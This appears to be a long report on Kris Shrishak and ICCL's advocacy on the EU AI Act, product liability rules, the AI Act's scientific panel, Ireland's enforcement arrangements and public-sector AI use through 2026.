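Accuracy, the share of answers that a system gets right, can be misleading. If 10 patients out of 1,000 have a disease, a system that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every sick patient. Other metrics, such as the share of sick patients the system finds, would reveal this failure.

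The other error was probably in the rules on data. Article 10 of the draft set rules for "training, validation and testing data sets", which are typical of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Some other methods, such as learning by trial and error, don't need all three. ICCL lists a Politico newsletter from the day after the notice that has the words "Technical errors exclude most machine learning techniques" in its title. The European AI & Society Fund credits ICCL with getting data requirements for two types of machine learning into Parliament's text.

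### What the adopted Act contains

Parliament and the member states agreed on the Act in December 2023 and adopted it in 2024. The table compares ICCL's main proposals with the text adopted that year.

| ICCL's proposal | Adopted Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" (Article 3(1)) | Yes, in effect |
| Outside assessment of systems without a fixed use | Separate duties for general-purpose models, but no compulsory outside assessment before release | No |
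| Mention other AI systems in the definition of foreseeable misuse | "including other AI systems" (Article 3(13)) | Yes |
| Test for risky combinations of low-risk systems | None | No |
| Monitor interaction with other AI systems after sale | Required "where relevant" (Article 72) | Mostly |
| All providers register | Providers of most listed high-risk systems register, as do those who decide that a listed system is not high-risk (Article 49) | Partly |
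| Report near-misses, without first finding a causal link | Serious incidents only, once a link is established or reasonably likely (Article 73) | No |
| Right to complain, with deadlines and standing | Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, but without a deadline or guaranteed standing (Article 85) | Partly |
| Right to sue providers and users under the Act | None | No |
| Remote, unannounced inspection and reverse engineering | Authorities may use both powers remotely (Article 74) | Yes |

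The result on accuracy is mixed. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for providers to declare the expected level of "performance metrics", but Article 15 still requires them to declare accuracy metrics. The data rules in Article 10 now apply "whenever such data sets are used". This wording removes the mismatch with other kinds of machine learning but adds no equivalent rules for them.

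Authorities can also demand a system's source code if they need it and other checks have not been enough. In May 2023, Shrishak complained that Parliament's committees wanted to deny them this access (McCourt, 2023, *European Parliament strengthens protection of citizens' fundamental rights in AI Act vote*). The final text largely returned to the Commission's first draft, which had included access to source code.

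### Whether ICCL caused the changes

When the two leading committees of Parliament published their draft report in spring 2022, ICCL (2022) announced that they had embraced many of its key amendments. The committees had deleted "human-defined", given individuals a right to complain and to go to court, and let the Commission inspect systems remotely. But they had kept "for a given set of objectives" and had not given the new powers to national authorities.

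The timing fits, and Benifei had received ICCL's letter on the definition. However, the committees did not explain why they deleted "human-defined", according to *EU Artificial Intelligence Act one year on*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The commentary noted that a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, refers only to "a given set of objectives". By May 2023 Parliament had changed the wording to "explicit or implicit objectives", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *European Parliament committees adopt their vision on the AI Act proposal*. The technology industry association CCIA welcomed the new definition in its statement *AI Act* (2023) because it matched the OECD's. Parliament may therefore have been following the OECD, with ICCL pushing in the same direction.

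Others had asked for a right to complain before ICCL did. ICCL's letter cites the EU's data protection authorities, who had pointed out the gap in June 2021. The European AI & Society Fund describes this right as a key aim of the Polish group Panoptykon and other organisations, but credits ICCL with advocating the new definition, the rules on general-purpose AI and the remote powers in Parliament's text. The Fund compiled its report from what grantees had told it, so this credit is largely based on ICCL's own account.

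ICCL's claim is strongest for the technical errors. The Fund's report describes ICCL as the only organisation to have found them and pressed for a correction, and states that the Commission dealt with them in May 2023, when it asked the European standards bodies to draft standards for high-risk AI. If that is right, ICCL very probably caused the correction. The correction matters because a company that meets those standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. The phrase "including other AI systems" is also close to what ICCL had proposed, although someone else could easily have thought of it.

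### The Product Liability Directive: December 2023

The revision of the liability rules went less well for ICCL. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive and a separate AI Liability Directive, and by the following spring ICCL had told the Fund that the Commission had accepted its key recommendations. But when Parliament and the member states agreed on the product directive on 14 December 2023, Shrishak (2023) called it "a lost opportunity for the EU" in *Product Liability Directive*.

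He got software included in the definition of a product. Manufacturers will be liable for as long as they control the product, which largely addresses his point about updates. He also welcomed compensation for psychological harm and corrupted data, and the exemption for free and open-source software. That exemption covers only software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*.

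The development risk defence stayed, although member states may remove it for certain sectors if the public interest justifies this. Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove, but Shrishak pointed out that victims would depend on how national courts used this power. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026), the rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

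The AI Liability Directive was meant to help victims get evidence, but it had made no progress by the time of the deal. Shrishak warned that people harmed by AI could be "left in a limbo". The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

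## Enforcing the AI Act, technical reports and public writing (2024 to 2026)

Shrishak was still a Senior Fellow at ICCL in October 2025, according to The Irish Times' *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears*. That appears to be the latest dated press report to give him that title, and undated biographies from IHREC and Tech Policy Press, a website about technology and democracy, use the same title. He also leads ICCL's work on the Product Liability Directive and the European Health Data Space, an EU law on access to electronic health records. Mayer Brown's *Speaker Bio*, a profile for a 2024 conference, says he advises legislators on both.

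Once the EU had adopted the AI Act, the Commission and the national governments had to decide who would enforce it and how. ICCL answered several of their consultations. One reopened the 2021 argument about what counts as an AI system, and in December 2024 ICCL made a submission on that definition and on the banned uses of AI. When the Commission published its guidelines on the definition, ICCL complained that they "fail to provide clarity". Shrishak, however, seems to have focused mostly on the independence of the people who would apply the Act.

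### A scientific panel without industry ties

The Commission itself supervises general-purpose AI models through its European AI Office. A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the office. The panel helps decide which models pose systemic risks and can send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. National authorities can also ask the panel for help.

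The Act requires these experts to be independent of AI providers. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, an ICCL letter to the Commission dated 24 September 2024, Shrishak and Ryan argued that this independence would be hard to achieve because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and universities, which gave them an indirect way to influence regulators. The letter cites Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who had compared the technology industry's effect on academic integrity with that of the tobacco industry. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grants might hesitate to vote for an alert about that company's model, even without being its employee.

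They also argued that if the panel was not objectively impartial, companies could get decisions overturned in court, as a drug company had done that March in a case against the Commission and the European Medicines Agency. This is probably the better argument to put to a regulator, because it holds even if every expert on the panel is honest. It also covers bias against companies as well as bias in their favour, since an expert with ties to one AI company might be too hard on its competitors.

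The Act requires the Commission to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. Shrishak and Ryan thought this was impossible given how widely the industry's money had spread. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

But this might leave few experts. In the letter, Shrishak and Ryan also quoted Jonathan Kanter, then the senior US antitrust official, as saying that in many fields it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". Yet they expected the Commission to fill the panel without difficulty, because it and the member states fund the best academics. That doesn't follow, because a researcher can have public and company grants at the same time. In a footnote, they suggested that if there were too few independent experts, the others could join the Act's advisory forum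 instead.

The Commission's draft rules, which it published in October 2024, went a long way towards ICCL's position. They barred experts with "financial or other interests" in a provider and made "absence of conflict of interest" a condition of selection. In ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), dated 8 November, Shrishak praised this and asked for further safeguards:

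- Anyone whose declaration of interests revealed a conflict should be ineligible. The preamble told the panel's organisers to consider "possible conflicts of interests" when they assigned tasks, and he wanted this changed, because a panel without conflicts would have none to consider.
- The AI Office should have a deadline for answering the panel's requests for documents and information. It should also publish each decision to grant or refuse a request, with reasons.
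- The rules on such requests should not mention trade secrets. Panel members already owe a duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties, so he saw no need to withhold information from them.

The final rules are weaker than the draft on the main point, conflicts of interest. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the Commission narrowed the requirement that experts have no conflicts to a requirement that they be independent of AI providers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), adopted on 7 March, experts may not, during their two-year term, work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including those of close family members, but a declared interest does not automatically disqualify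 them. The Commission could therefore appoint someone who owns shares in an AI company or used to work for one, if it was satisfied that the person was impartial.

The regulation also requires the panel's secretariat to "identify and manage potential conflicts of interests", the approach ICCL had called impossible. The preamble still mentions possible conflicts and protects trade secrets. The Commission must publish the members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, so journalists and groups like ICCL can at least check them. The regulation's list of what to publish does not include the AI Office's answers to the panel's requests.

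Managing conflicts of interest can work for individual tasks, because the Commission can give a file on one company to an expert with no connection to it. It is less suited to votes. On a panel of 60, an alert needs a majority of all members (31 votes), and a request for information from a company needs the support of a third (20). The panel's rules of procedure have to determine whether a member with an interest in the company may take part.

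### Who should enforce the Act in Ireland

For most other AI systems, enforcement is up to the member states, each of which chooses its own market surveillance authorities. Shrishak set out what Ireland should do in ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024), sent in July. He wrote that Ireland was losing credibility as the EU's main technology regulator because it had been so slow to enforce the GDPR, and that the AI Act was an opportunity to change this. He proposed to divide the work as follows:

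| AI systems | Authority |
|---|---|
| In products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices | The authority that already checks the product |
| Banned uses, and most uses on the high-risk list | A central authority, such as the Data Protection Commission |
| High-risk uses in a sector that has a market surveillance authority | That authority |
| High-risk uses in financial services, including credit scoring | The Central Bank or the financial ombudsman |

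The central authority would also employ technical experts whom all the other regulators could consult. A pool of outside experts, again without any real or perceived conflict of interest, would advise on specialised questions. Shrishak wanted the regulators to be "investigative and sceptical" and to have a legal right to exchange information with each other and with human rights bodies. He also suggested an advisory forum with civil society groups, trade unions and people often affected by AI, such as teachers and actors.

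The Act requires every country to take part in a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. Shrishak asked for a separate unit to run Ireland's sandbox so that running it would not take staff away from enforcement.

In September 2025 the government chose a more distributed system. Existing regulators would each supervise AI in their own sector, and a new National AI Office would coordinate them from August 2026. The Law Society Gazette's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* lists the Minister for Enterprise and the Minister for Transport among the authorities, though they are not regulators in the usual sense.

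The new office was to be part of the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. The department's minister, Peter Burke, said in The Irish Post's *Ireland launches national office for artificial intelligence* that the office would keep Ireland "a trusted destination for innovation and investment in AI". He also spoke of "proportionate regulation" and of balancing innovation with safeguards. These are reasons for having an office, but Burke does not appear to have explained publicly why it should be in his department.

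Shrishak and ICCL's executive director, Joe O'Brien, objected to this on 21 October 2025 before the AI committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. They called for an independent body like the Data Protection Commission, with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts, according to RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government*. "It should not be housed within any of the Government departments," Shrishak told the committee. In 2024, ICCL had wanted the government to use an existing independent regulator. Now that the government was creating a new one, ICCL wanted it to be just as independent.

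There is a good case for this. The Department of Enterprise exists partly to attract investment, and many of the companies the Act regulates invest in Ireland. An office inside one department would also find it awkward to coordinate an investigation of another.

### What the government set up

In February 2026, less than four months after the hearing, the government published an outline of its legislation that made the office an independent statutory body. Law Society Gazette's *AI Office will be statutory independent body* (2026) reported that ICCL was pleased with this and with a proposal to give the supervising bodies the resources they needed. According to Irish Legal News' *More details about Irish implementation of EU AI Act*, ICCL said the outline contained most of its recommendations from July 2024. ICCL may have influenced this change, but the government had other advice as well.

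IHREC's *Observations on the General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill* were more cautious. IHREC welcomed the outline but was concerned that Ireland might put its wish to be competitive and attractive to technology companies ahead of fundamental rights.

The full bill followed on 17 June. In *Ireland's AI Office is five weeks away* (2026), a column for TechCentral.ie, Marie Boran pointed out that the bill no longer made the office a market surveillance authority. The office would coordinate, and the sectoral regulators would do all the investigating. She added that this might conflict with the AI Act, because the office was to be Ireland's single point of contact, which Article 70(2) requires to be a market surveillance authority.

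President Connolly signed the bill on 21 July. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) still does not list market surveillance among the office's functions, so Boran's objection seems to stand. The Department has promised further legislation for the autumn, partly because of the Digital Omnibus, a set of EU amendments that also changes the AI Act.

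The result is close to what Shrishak asked for in form:

- **Independence.** The office is a statutory body outside the Department but under its remit. Burke approved the appointment of its seven board members, one of whom, Michelle Kearney, was working in the Department at the time and had led the creation of the office, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026).
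- **Leadership.** It has a chief executive instead of a commissioner. The first is Paul Byrne, who came from the Medical Council, the regulator of doctors.
- **Experts.** It gives the other authorities access to technical expertise, as Shrishak had proposed in 2024.
- **Purpose.** It must also "drive AI innovation and adoption", which he had not proposed. His plan for the sandbox was meant to keep help for companies apart from enforcement.

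In substance it is further from ICCL's 2024 plan, under which the central authority would have investigated most high-risk uses itself. A complaint about software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have gone to the Data Protection Commission or a similar body. It will now presumably go to the Workplace Relations Commission, which deals with employment disputes and may need the AI Office's experts to understand the software. The Irish Times (2026) counted 15 national authorities in an August editorial about "spreading the burden widely".

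Because the AI Office has no enforcement powers, its independence matters less than that of the 15 authorities. If the ministers keep the roles the government gave them in 2025, the Minister for Enterprise will be responsible for both promoting AI and enforcing part of the law on it.

### AI in public services

At the October 2025 hearing, Shrishak also talked about the State's own use of AI. The Department of Justice had used three chatbots to answer questions about immigration and international protection. According to The Irish Times, he told the committee that freedom of information requests had revealed that the Department introduced all three without inviting tenders, assessing the risks or the environmental impact, or testing for bias.

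A chatbot that only answers questions is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the Department may not have had to do all of this. But someone who gets a wrong answer about an asylum deadline can lose a great deal, and is unlikely to know enough Irish law to notice the mistake. ICCL wanted the State to explain how it decides to use AI and how it will tell people when it uses it.

Rebecca Keatinge of IHREC gave the committee an example from the Netherlands, where the tax authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child benefit claims. The algorithm treated citizenship as a risk factor, and its use harmed tens of thousands of people. This case is more serious than that of the Irish chatbots because the algorithm helped decide whom to investigate, whereas the chatbots gave information. The remedy in both cases is to test a system before using it on the public.

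The committee published its first interim report, with 85 recommendations, in December 2025 (William Fry, *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*). One recommendation is that every public body using AI in its services should publish a yearly report on the benefits, disadvantages and any inequalities it has found (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*). These reports would give the public some of the information that ICCL had to request under freedom of information law, but only after the system was in use.

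ICCL had found a similar problem in Brussels. In October 2024 the European Parliament chose Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run a new historical archive. In April 2025, ICCL reported that the system could not correctly identify the first president of the European Commission, Walter Hallstein. A newer model would probably get this right, but a public body has to test the version it is going to use.

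In September 2026, McNally (2026) reported in *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status* that ICCL had warned of shortcomings in the department's system for immigration applicants, which it said created "a real risk of harm" to some of the most vulnerable people in society. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, so a case like this could become an early test of Ireland's arrangements for enforcing the Act.

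### Privacy washing

Shrishak has also returned to the subject of his research. With Emiliano De Cristofaro, Thorsten Strufe and Carmela Troncoso, he organised a 2025 seminar on PETs and AI at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science workshops. The four wrote the 17-page report, *PETs and AI: Privacy Washing and the Need for a PETs Evaluation Framework*, with Felix Morsbach. It is the first publication dblp lists for Shrishak since his doctorate.

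"Privacy washing", a variation on "greenwashing", generally means presenting a product as good for privacy when it does little to protect anyone. With PETs this can happen even if the cryptography is perfect. When the three colleagues use MPC to work out their average salary, the protocol reveals only the average, as promised, but any two of them can multiply it by three, subtract their own salaries and learn what the third one earns. An evaluation of the protocol alone would find nothing wrong, so an evaluation also has to consider what the result reveals, who receives it and what they can do with it.

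### Articles and press comment

Shrishak has written for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Nikkei Asia and Euronews, according to IHREC's biography of him. He also contributes to Tech Policy Press, where he and Zuzanna Warso wrote about AI's environmental impact. He raised the same issue about the Department of Justice's chatbots.

More often, journalists quote him in their own articles. IHREC's biography of him lists comments in The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Politico and The Irish Times, and television interviews with CNN, the BBC and France 24. Euronews has interviewed him and published his writing.
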